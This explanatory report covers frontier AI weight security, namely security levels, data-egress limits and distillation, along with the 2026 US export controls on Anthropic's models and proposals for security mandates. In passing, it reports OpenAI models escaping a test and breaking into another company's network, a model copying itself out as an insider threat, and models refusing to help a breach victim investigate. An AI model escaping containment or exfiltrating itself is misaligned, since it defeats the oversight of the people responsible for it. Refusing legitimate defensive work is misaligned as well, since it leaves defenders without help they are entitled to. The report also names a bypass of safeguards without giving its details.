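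*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet stop such an attacker. It thought the necessary defences might take five years to develop and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. It also thought nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against these attackers. Hosted access runs over the internet, so on RAND's assessment a developer could not have given hundreds of hospitals and utilities this access while protecting the model at SL5.

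For critical infrastructure, the thieves who matter most are cybercrime groups, which extort hospitals, and states, which might want to disable a power grid. It takes SL3 to stop cybercrime groups and at least SL4 to stop states. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that give hackers serious help, but that is too low to stop either group.

### How the main defences work

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is one of the simplest defences. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of theft per year, a developer with three copies would face a risk of about 3 percent, and one with 30 copies about 26 percent. At SL3 a developer keeps the weights in a few central places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any further copy.

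Most employees need to use a model but not to read its weights. RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out. No more than 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 should be able to copy them. Some of its experts wanted to limit access of any kind to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

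Programs that can read the weights are also a security risk. Even with a tool that returns only one weight at a time, someone could run it until they had the whole model. Popular software for debugging, and for studying how a model works inside, often has full access to the weights. A developer that wants to reach SL3 has to replace these tools or move them to an isolated network, which makes work harder for safety researchers as well as for everyone else who uses them.

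Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *Confidential computing* keeps that step inside a protected part of the chip. The chip creates the key itself, never releases it, and runs only code that the developer has approved. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chips. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that chip makers still did not promise to stop physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also relied on a separate processor for part of their isolation.

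RAND recommends developing a dedicated device for running models, based on the tamper-resistant boxes in which companies keep their most valuable encryption keys. It would accept a question and return an answer, but have no command for exporting the weights.

A developer can test these defences by paying people to attack them. At SL3 an elite outside team gets a large budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's login, since a real thief might have all of these. At SL4 the testers also try to get the weights out. Developers can also plant fake weights that set off an alarm when an intruder opens the file, although many of RAND's experts thought such traps ineffective.

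### Setting a limit on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even if the developer has no idea how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of how far text can be compressed, puts the principle simply: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The time a thief needs is

days = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bytes allowed out per day.

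A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). If the developer limits the data leaving its data centre to 10 GB a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by six to seven months, and on that estimate anyone could by then download an open-weight model that was about as good.

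But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a model can still work well at half a byte per parameter, which reduces the file in the example to 500 GB. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability, and they suspect that larger models might shrink as much as 100-fold.

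| What the thief has to copy | Size | Days at 100 GB a day | Days at 10 GB a day | Days at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2,000 GB | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| A version 16 times smaller | 125 GB | 1.25 | 12.5 | 125 |
| A version 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

A developer that based its limit on the full file could therefore think that copying the weights would take 200 days when it would take two. For SL4, RAND gives the example of limiting outgoing data to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the full file that is 100 GB a year, and the version 100 times smaller could be copied in 73 days. RAND also advises developers to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their real size. The limit then falls to 10 GB a year, or about 27 megabytes a day, and even the smallest version would take two years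 to copy.

It is easy to set a limit too high, as one of RAND's suggestions for SL3 shows. RAND proposes that each approved researcher could get 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, or 30 percent of the file in the example. Elsewhere RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent.

A page of text takes up about 3,000 bytes, so a limit of 27 megabytes a day allows roughly 9,000 pages. That would be plenty for a small research team, but a public service that sent ten pages a day to each of a million customers would send out 30 gigabytes, over 1,000 times the limit. This is one reason RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought such limits could be very effective without hindering legitimate use, while others thought they would greatly hinder it and still not work.

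Developers can narrow this gap by compressing a model's answers before they leave the data centre and setting a lower limit on outgoing data, because text compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more radical idea in which the best model only answers short questions from a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

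Another option is to check the model's answers, since a thief who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a separate computer repeat the model's calculations with the same random numbers. It should produce almost exactly the same words, so unexplained differences are suspicious. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. The paper estimates that a 1,000 GB model that could leak in about a day without the check would take more than 200 days with it. A thief who first made the file 16 times smaller could still finish in about two weeks, so a public service would also need a limit on outgoing data.

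### Turning SL5 into a standard

RAND described SL5 but did not specify it in enough detail for anyone to build. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit started in March 2025, is trying to supply that detail. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of about 40 people. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

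Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on the measures that take longest to build. Under the draft, the developer trains models and uses them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept inside that network in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and hardware caps how much data can leave. Anything over the cap must be moved on encrypted drives. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US officials handle top-secret intelligence, with shielding against leaking radio signals and double doors that let people in one at a time.

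The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether even several layers of encryption could protect a long-distance cable from a state. If encryption could not, developers could no longer train one model across distant data centres in the usual way, because the sites exchange far too much data to send by courier. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but does not yet include defences specifically against that.

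*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors in 2024, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also worked on *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda in which more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked what the field should do. They ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights eighth. A specification for top-quality hostile testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and none of the top six projects on that measure was hardware for protecting weights.

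Three of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. A shared specification would make it easier to tell a serious test from a superficial one, whoever sells it. But two people co-wrote both the 2024 report and the agenda, so the agenda is not independent confirmation that RAND's priorities were right.

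### Where developers stand

No leading developer seems to have claimed publicly that it meets SL4 or SL5. Anthropic (2026) says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights, but can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its current standard, ASL-3, is not the same as RAND's SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, whereas SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

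The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for a model that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Neither threshold is about attacks on infrastructure. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that under the old policy Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise the more careful company falls behind.

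Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes an April plan to finish the first phase of a small prototype of an isolated network by 15 May. In May the company moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built the prototype and was measuring how much it slowed work, but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also built a working check that answers come from a particular set of weights, similar in purpose to the one Rinberg and colleagues tested.

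In an April report on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its processes, including those for security. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk with that model, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable ones. It has since built more capable models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has fixed the problems, because it removes details that might help an attacker from its public security plans. Its staff and board see the full plans.

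### No confirmed theft so far

The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and nobody seems to have confirmed one since. But in 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and the Mistral model that a customer's employee posted.

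The closest case to a theft of model weights in 2026 is probably the break-in at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached customers' incomplete models. Fireworks has not said that a frontier model was among them. OpenAI found no sign that the engineer accused of planting a recorder had taken weights, and Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached any weights.

This is decent evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably have tried to sell a stolen model or demanded a ransom. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a state. Several of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The CIA, for example, took nearly a year to notice the theft of its hacking tools.

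### Copying a model from its outputs

A company that wants a model like a rival's may be able to get one without stealing the weights. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Training on worked solutions takes much less effort than discovering how to solve the problems. A million one-page answers come to only about 3 GB, and they leave the developer's servers as ordinary replies to customers, so even perfect security for the weights would not prevent this kind of copying.

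The copier doesn't get the original model, however, and needs a reasonably good model to start with and the computing power to train it. The trained model tends to be strongest on the kinds of question the copier asked. Someone who wanted a model with hacking skills would have to ask many questions about hacking, which developers watch most closely.

Developers therefore have to defend against distillation by controlling who uses a model and how much. RAND suggests limiting how many answers each account can get and looking for suspicious patterns both within and across accounts, since a copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has filters that flag distillation requests, which it can then refuse or pass to a weaker model.

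These measures don't catch everyone in time, as the US agencies' September warning about six Chinese firms showed. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that only one case in Anthropic's September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that it was a distillation case. Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't recover the answers the model had already given them.

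### Is high security worth the cost?

Protecting weights takes a lot of resources, mostly researchers' time. If working on an isolated network made research 10 percent slower, a year's work would take about 41 days longer. If a theft would erase a developer's lead of 180 to 210 days over its rivals, isolation would be worth the delay only if it cut the chance of theft by about 21 percentage points a year. These figures are rough, and a developer might not need to isolate all its research. But they suggest why a company could reasonably put less demanding measures first, as Anthropic did in May.

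Many of RAND's recommendations are cheaper than reaching SL5. RAND thought developers could carry out most of the urgent ones within about a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and improving red-teaming. Cost is a strong objection to requiring SL5 for every model, but a weak one to requiring SL3 for a model that is good at hacking. If only one company pays for security, it may still lose ground to its competitors, which is one reason some people want laws that require it.

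Open-weight models will match a stolen model within months if it was already on sale when it was stolen. The most valuable models to steal, however, are often those that developers have not yet released, and these give the thief a longer lead. If a developer keeps a model for 90 days before releasing it, and open-weight models catch up 180 to 210 days after the release, someone who steals it on the first day has 270 to 300 days with a tool that the public can't match. Many power and water plants would go most of that time without another chance to install patches.

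The thief could also use the model without its safeguards. Fable 5's filters are separate programs that run on Anthropic's servers, so a copy of the weights would not include them, and the thief could train away the model's refusals. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models too, so this matters only while the stolen model is better than those models.

Sabotage is a reason for high security that doesn't depend on who is ahead. An intruder who can change the weights could train a model to overlook a flaw in pump controllers, and water companies that used the model to check their software would conclude that the software was safe. Distillation wouldn't help a saboteur, who needs access to the original weights. RAND's report concentrates on theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent tampering, and Anthropic gives tampering as the main reason for checking where its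 models' answers come from.

A rival also cannot distil a model that has no outside users. Theft may therefore be the only way to get an unreleased model, so the case for strict protection is strongest in the months before release. A developer can also isolate the model more easily then, because no customers need to reach it over the internet. Once a model is on general sale, spending heavily to protect its weights makes little sense if distillation remains easy.

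It is hard to decide when to start, because chip makers need years to add security features and a company can't quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broad programme of security improvements is due to finish in July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If all three dates are right, developers will have models that states badly want to steal at least a year before they can protect them at SL5. Work started now on the buildings and chips would be wasted if AI progress slowed, but a developer that waits for proof that it needs them will go without them for years.

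## Export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can shut out a thief or a careless partner within hours, and can shut out everyone else just as quickly if a government tells it to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide in response. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the request of officials.

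### From the launch to the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which was released to the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to the Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to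 either model. Anthropic switched both off for all customers.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

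### How a rule about foreigners closed access for everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter instead covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

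Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore barred a Canadian engineer at a Texas hospital from using the models, just as it barred one in Toronto. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. Because the order took effect immediately, the only safe way to comply was to turn the models off.

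Lawyers have questioned three steps in the department's reasoning: treating the model itself as controlled technology, treating sending a prompt and getting a reply as an export, and applying a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to the whole world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

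The department's best reply is that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough to make access an export. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs. Handing over the weights would much more clearly be an export.

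### The security reason

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown thinks that risk has some factual basis, given what the models can do. The immediate cause was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. On 14 June, a senior official gave Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning as a further reason (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

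The bypass was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which vetted partners already used with fewer safeguards, and it may have been a weak reason to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Older public models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

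Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. The classifier makes defenders' work harder because it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Defenders already had problems with American models' refusals. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators noted that the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help.

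### Which defenders lost access

| Who was affected | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | 14 days, plus time to reconnect |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days |
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | About 19 days |
| Everyone except about 20 companies | GPT-5.6 | 13 days |

The approved organisations included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, for whom the loss was probably small. It shortened their head start by about two weeks, and only for flaws that Mythos 5 could find and older models could not. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and CISA had just received full access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

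The order was meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign spies, but it also ended access for parts of the NSA, which helps defend against them. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports an official's claim that these included the teams that test the government's own networks, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

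Allied countries fared worse than the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that only US organisations regained access on 26 June. Early that month, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic had announced about 150 new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries. Some were still undergoing security checks, so they may have lost promised access rather than access they already had. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on when its foreign partners could use the model.

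Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands reacted by calling access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. CISA's acting director doesn't apply that label even to American systems. A foreign power company that plans its repairs around an American model now has to allow for losing it overnight. It could keep an open-weight model in reserve, which nobody can switch off, but the best of those are Chinese and several months behind the frontier.

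Alex Stamos organised the security experts' letter against the controls, and nearly 150 people signed it. He told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". This claim was too strong, since American defenders had Mythos 5 back ten days later. His worry makes more sense for public models. If a developer can lose its product because the model found some ordinary bugs, the developer has good reason to make its next model refuse such work.

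### The argument that this is licensing

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Critics argue that the administration created one anyway, in five steps:

1. On 2 June the order invited developers to submit models for a voluntary review.
2. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale when officials wanted it withdrawn, and on 12 June the Commerce Department forced its hand.
3. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to customers whom officials had approved.
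4. The same day, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to a list of organisations that he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
5. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee what could happen to companies that don't follow the order's pathway. The bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", he said, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

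The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though it concedes that no single step does. Some outside the left make a similar argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, described the order as a licensing system in practice and complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements.

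A White House official rejected the description in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". A product that needs a licence is normally illegal until the government permits it, whereas American developers may release a model unless the government acts. The order against Anthropic looks more like a recall, in which a regulator takes a product off the market after someone reports a fault. The order lasted 18 days, and the government had its export powers long before the executive order. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

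The comparison with a recall fits Anthropic fairly well but not OpenAI, whose model wasn't yet on the market and had no publicly reported fault. Kessler's remark also undermines the White House's position, because a review is hardly voluntary if the government may punish a company for skipping it. And after the controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which partners could use it.

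That summer, the system therefore worked much like licensing for the two leading developers, but without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that normally come with a licence. The White House's position would be stronger if a developer had refused a request without consequences, but the only publicly known refusal ended in export controls a day later.

### Retaliation, favouritism and conditions on release

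Whoever decides which companies get a powerful model, and when, can use that decision for purposes other than security. Critics give both actual and hypothetical examples of this.

| Concern | What has happened | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute | The June controls were a further punishment |
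| Favouring firms | Officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers individually | They chose customers, or held back a rival, for political or financial reasons |
| Favouring political allies | Some developers gave large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions | A donor or a political party got a model early as a reward |
| Conditions unrelated to security | Trump issued an order against "woke AI" | Officials made a model's political content a condition of release |

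Trump instructed the agencies in February, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use Anthropic's models. A federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power (Brennan Center, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had both publicly attacked the company (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

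It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the June controls were revenge. Officials imposed them only on Anthropic, over an ability that the company said its competitors' models also had. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, though he said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on "a phone call". However, officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before they ordered it to, and they dropped the controls once it had changed its safeguards. They also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, told his followers that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

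The pattern fits alarm about hacking at least as well as revenge, though the feud may have made officials less patient. But officials who first used a power out of alarm can later use it for other purposes. In October, Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line and that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was off the table (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Keeping companies in line is a much broader aim than keeping a model from Chinese or Russian intelligence.

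The Center for American Progress argues that the public might never find out if officials named the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delayed a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested, because the rules for choosing partners are secret. Both examples are hypothetical, and the center has no evidence that either has happened.

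The same is true of conditions on release. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a term that could mean many things. Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Those changes may all have concerned hacking, but outsiders can't confirm that without a list of them.

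### Checks on the power to withdraw a model

In their letter of 3 August, the senators asked the administration to explain its criteria, including how it distinguishes an isolated bypass from an unacceptable danger. They also asked for the legal basis for any changes officials had requested to a model. Publishing these requested changes would make it much harder for officials to impose political conditions, and they could black out the details that would help an attacker. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, so that the same rule applies to every developer.

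A shared scale for judging bypasses would help too. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion. The companies have an interest in low scores, so someone else, perhaps CAISI, should do the scoring in a dispute.

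**Time limits.** An emergency order could lapse after seven days unless officials justified it in writing. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have returned on 19 June, 12 days earlier than it did, if officials had not renewed the order. The new classifier might not have been ready by then, so a strict limit with no option to renew could put a dangerous model back on sale before it was fixed. But seven days is enough time for officials to write down their reasons, and the company could then reply with evidence.

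**Court review.** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The controls ended a week later, and courts seldom rule that quickly. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate rather than sue. Court review would be weakest in a case like OpenAI's, where the company had agreed to an informal request and a judge would have had no order to strike down.

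**Congress.** The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. The president could probably veto an override, and even a quick vote might come too late for an 18-day shutdown. Congress could do more by setting the rules in advance. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review whichever legal authority officials use. If these safeguards covered only export controls, an administration that lost its export powers could use sanctions or government contracts instead. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

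None of these checks would give a foreign hospital or power company much protection. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become crises, but the United States could still act alone in an emergency.

Changing how officials write these orders could help defenders sooner. Lutnick's second letter listed approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees. Anthropic had already vetted its Glasswing partners before 12 June, so he could have attached a similar list, including allied operators, to the first letter. Few infrastructure defenders would then have lost access to Mythos 5.

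## Proposals to require security from AI developers

Export controls let the US government decide who may use a model, but they don't require developers to protect it from theft. No general federal law seems to require this either. In 2026 a campaign group, OpenAI and the British government proposed new security requirements. Some requirements were already in force in Europe and California.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

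In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the non-profit that later led the call to publish the White House framework, asked the president to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector broadly, to include models and their weights, AI data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver models to customers. According to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), ARI wants CISA to lead the sector, partly because CISA already works across the whole government.

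The president could designate the sector in a memorandum, without Congress. The lead agency would then identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage and give them priority for federal help. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. Johnson reports that companies in designated sectors also get services such as incident response, security software and live warnings, often for free.

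ARI also wants designation to bring AI companies under a 2022 law on incident reporting. Once CISA's rule under that law takes effect, covered companies will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The largest cloud companies probably fall under the law already, as part of the information technology sector. Designation would make clear that the law also covers AI developers and specialised hosts.

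Designation as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself make a developer encrypt its weights, screen its staff or admit inspectors. Hospitals and water utilities have belonged to designated sectors for years, and many still have weak security. ARI therefore asks Congress for a separate power to set minimum standards, and for a CISA task force to audit the physical, computer and personnel security of AI data centres. These standards and audits are the parts of the proposal most likely to prevent theft, and the president can't establish them by memorandum.

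CISA judges a candidate sector by whether its members have something in common, whether its failure could cause severe harm, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. ARI's best evidence concerns severe harm and the gap in existing rules. A few companies build the models that many others rely on, so one tampered model could affect banks and hospitals at the same time. Attackers have also begun to target data centres, as in the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's. No agency has overall responsibility for dangers such as stolen weights or poisoned training data.

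The government has turned down similar requests. In 2024 President Biden renewed the list of sectors without adding space systems or the bioeconomy, which CISA had put forward for evaluation. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate space sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI's risks are distinctive and that no existing regulator covers them. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but the space objection less well, because ARI's own case depends on AI being part of every other sector.

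Existing lead agencies also have some responsibility for AI, and had to assess its risks to their sectors by January 2024. GAO, Congress's audit office, found gaps in the guidance Homeland Security gave them. Better guidance might help a hospital that uses AI, but it would do little to protect the company that built the model.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, but he predicts that agencies will fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have recently had more say over AI than CISA. He also notes that ANCHOR-CI, the new arrangement for confidential talks, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which could bring in OpenAI or Anthropic within weeks. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place"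 in how well they work, so adding a 17th of the same kind might not achieve much.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower critical infrastructure sector that covers only AI data centres, along with federal security baselines and more money and staff for CISA. This sector would be easier to define, and CISA's acting director already thinks such data centres probably qualify. However, it could leave out developers' offices, where engineers may have access to model weights. The extra staff may matter more than the sector designation, because CISA has been losing people and would have to learn a new industry.

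### How other industries enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) looks for lessons in American industries that already have security rules. The RAND team also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security profession. The regimes the team compared work roughly as follows.

| Industry | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What a company risks |
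|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal inspectors, with mock attacks on each plant at least every three years | Fines or shutdown |
| Chemicals (until 2023) | Homeland Security, through 18 performance standards | Federal inspectors, after the plant submits a security plan | Fines or an order to stop operating |
| Electricity | An industry body, NERC, with federal approval | Auditors from NERC's regional bodies | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day |
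| Health care | Health department, which asks for "reasonable and appropriate" protection | Investigators, mostly after a complaint or breach | Fines and a supervised repair plan |
| Classified contracts | Federal government | Defense Department inspectors | Loss of clearance, and so of the work |
| Other sensitive defence contracts | Defense Department, using NIST's controls | The company itself, and increasingly outside assessors | Loss of contracts, or a fraud suit for false statements |
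| Cloud services for agencies | Federal government, using NIST's controls | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of authorisation |
| Payment cards | Card companies | Outside assessors for large merchants, self-assessment for most small ones | Charges, or no more card payments |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable leader, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a meaningful penalty for noncompliance. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply. Requirements should also be proportionate to the risk and to what a company can manage.

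The health care approach looks least suitable for model weights. An investigator who arrives after a breach can make a hospital protect its remaining records, but a developer can't recall a stolen model. The nuclear approach fits better because it tests defences before a real attack. The commission requires plants to be ready for attackers who have help from an insider, much as RAND's SL3 requires testers to start with an employee's login.

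The federal chemical security programme required plants to screen people with access to dangerous chemicals, and CISA inspected the plants. The programme depended on one law, which Congress let expire in July 2023, and CISA lost the power to enforce the requirements. CISA's experience of compulsory security inspections would be useful for AI, but a temporary law could leave developers' security unchecked once it expired.

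For AI developers, the RAND team set out four options.
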